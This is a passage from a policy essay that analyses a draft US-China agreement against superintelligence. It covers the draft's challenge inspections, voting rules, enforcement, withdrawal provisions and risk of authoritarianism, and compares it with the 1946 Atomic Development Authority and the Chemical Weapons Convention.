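This matters most for surprise visits, called challenge inspections in the draft. A state has to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the whole Council must agree to every inspection, so the United States and China could each block any inspection on their own soil.

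The draft partly makes up for this. Both countries would run their own intelligence operations and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods might well uncover a secret data center, but it would be hard to prove what its chips were doing without going inside.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea of challenge inspections, has a better voting rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The United States and China have both accepted that rule, so the AI coalition could let an inspection proceed unless both countries objected. This would be the most useful change to the draft, but it might not be enough, because no state asked for a challenge inspection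 in the convention's first 25 years, and American law allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds.

The Director-General serves for four years and can serve a second term. The Council can recall him, but it acts by consensus, so apparently neither government could remove him alone. That gives him more protection than José Bustani had at the chemical weapons organization, though either government could still deny him a second term. In an emergency he can immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters and research, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft should also bar him from reissuing the same order when it expires.

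Other countries have more to fear from the two governments than from him. If a French company wanted to train a medium-sized model, it would have to show the Technical Body its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but the Technical Body would share information about the run with both governments. Hans Blix wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, but here it would also flow back to governments. A government could learn a foreign company's methods, or delay its training run to help a domestic competitor. Sealed computers that check the code without revealing it would reduce the risk of methods leaking. Requiring reasons for a refusal, with a right of appeal, would reduce the risk of unfair delays.

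### Enforcement and leaving

The coalition would have no troops. Its members would enforce the agreement themselves, starting with diplomacy, sanctions and a refusal to sell chips to states outside the agreement. If those failed, they could take "protective actions" to disrupt a dangerous project, which might mean disabling its computers. The draft includes a process for settling disputes so that members don't take such actions needlessly.

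David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Second World War, but their alliance ended soon after Germany and Japan surrendered. Germany and Japan had also been visibly attacking their neighbors, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat. Even if the United States and China both became convinced that it is, the comparison would be more reassuring about a violation by a small state than about one by either of them, because the other would have to risk war to enforce the rules.

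There might also be very little warning. At the per-chip speed the draft assumes for 16 chips, a data center with 100,000 H100s could pass the banned threshold in under three hours and complete a training run 100 times larger in about 12 days. Passing the threshold wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. But either run would give much less warning than the year that the planners of 1946 expected.

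Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They would rather keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI. Slow connections between chips might help, because with present methods they allow a finished model to run but make it hard to train a new one. The Council might also be able to switch chips off remotely.

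If a state left the agreement, members would treat it as an outsider, normally refusing to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them and trying to stop it from building superintelligence. The draft also makes it harder for a member to prepare to leave. Every transfer of chipmaking machines needs the approval of the Council, which must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The Council can also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. These rules might keep a small country from leaving, but little of the agreement would remain if the United States or China left.

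The restrictions are supposed to end when AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The draft suggests some conditions, such as a record of several years of solving safety problems, but leaves the details open. Because the Council acts by consensus, a government whose AI industry was behind could keep the ban in place long after the danger had passed. One remedy would be to let the powers over researchers expire every five years unless the Council renewed them, while the limits on training stayed in force. But if those powers lapsed for a year, the remaining limits would become three times weaker at the past rate of progress.

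### Could it become a tyranny?

Two members of the team, Barnett and Scher, raised this danger before they wrote the treaty. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how centralized control of computing could avoid authoritarianism. It rates the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under a global halt, which is lower than under an American race to dominate AI but no lower than under light regulation like today's.

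The draft's main answer is that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unmatched power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects that to happen soon, but it barely addresses how dangerous the coalition itself would be. The draft adds that governments already watch people, inspect nuclear plants and restrict research, but these examples only show that governments can do such things, which nobody disputed.

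Some of the safeguards are more convincing. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and two rival governments could each veto the authority's decisions. Either government would find it hard to use the coalition to rule the other. But the rivalry protects people mainly from the foreign government. Each country would set up an agency to punish its own researchers for forbidden work, and the articles on research give researchers no right to appeal. If the Chinese or American government used its list of researchers to harass critics, the other would have little reason to risk the agreement over it.

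The end of the ban might be the most dangerous moment. One possible condition for lifting it is the creation of a single, globally monitored AI project. Whoever ran that project could gain the power that the ban had kept from everyone else. The draft only partly answers the question about authoritarianism for the years of the halt, and it leaves open the harder problem of who would run the project afterward.

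### What the two bodies would lack

Neither body would be a singleton. They would have no armies or taxes of their own, and neither could overrule a great power on matters outside its field. A host country could have taken the plants of the Authority proposed in 1946 by force. The AI coalition would own no data centers, and it could do very little if either of its leading members refused to cooperate.

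Having no soldiers makes both bodies harder for their own staff to misuse, because a Director-General couldn't use them to seize control of the world. Since they would add less risk, they could be worth creating even if they were less likely to act. But they would be weak against a great power, which in both cases is the offender that matters most.

The AI coalition would have power over countries outside it, because the United States and China could together force almost any of them to comply. In this one field, the rest of the world would live under something close to a singleton and have no vote in it.

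| | Atomic Development Authority, with Baruch's changes | Agreement against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What suggests it would act | Expert staff, and a seizure that nobody could overlook | Fear of extinction, if both governments come to share it |
| What it may do | Own uranium and thorium, run dangerous plants and license the rest | Limit training, monitor chips and restrict research |
| Who controls it | A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, with no veto for violators | The United States and China, each with a veto |
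| Who watches it | The same UN body, and states that work with its staff | The two governments, with full access to its information |
| What makes its limits hold | Similar plants in rival countries | Each government's fear that the other will break out |
| How it can change or end | New knowledge can move the line between safe and dangerous work, but Baruch gave no end date | The Council can change the limits, and the ban lasts until its members agree to lift it |
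| Weakest point | The United States keeps its bombs while others open their mines | Each leading member can block an inspection of itself |
| Most useful change | Seal the bombs as the mines open | Let an inspection proceed unless both members object |

Governments are still far from creating any such body. By November 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to hold talks on superintelligence and warn each other of serious incidents, and President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).
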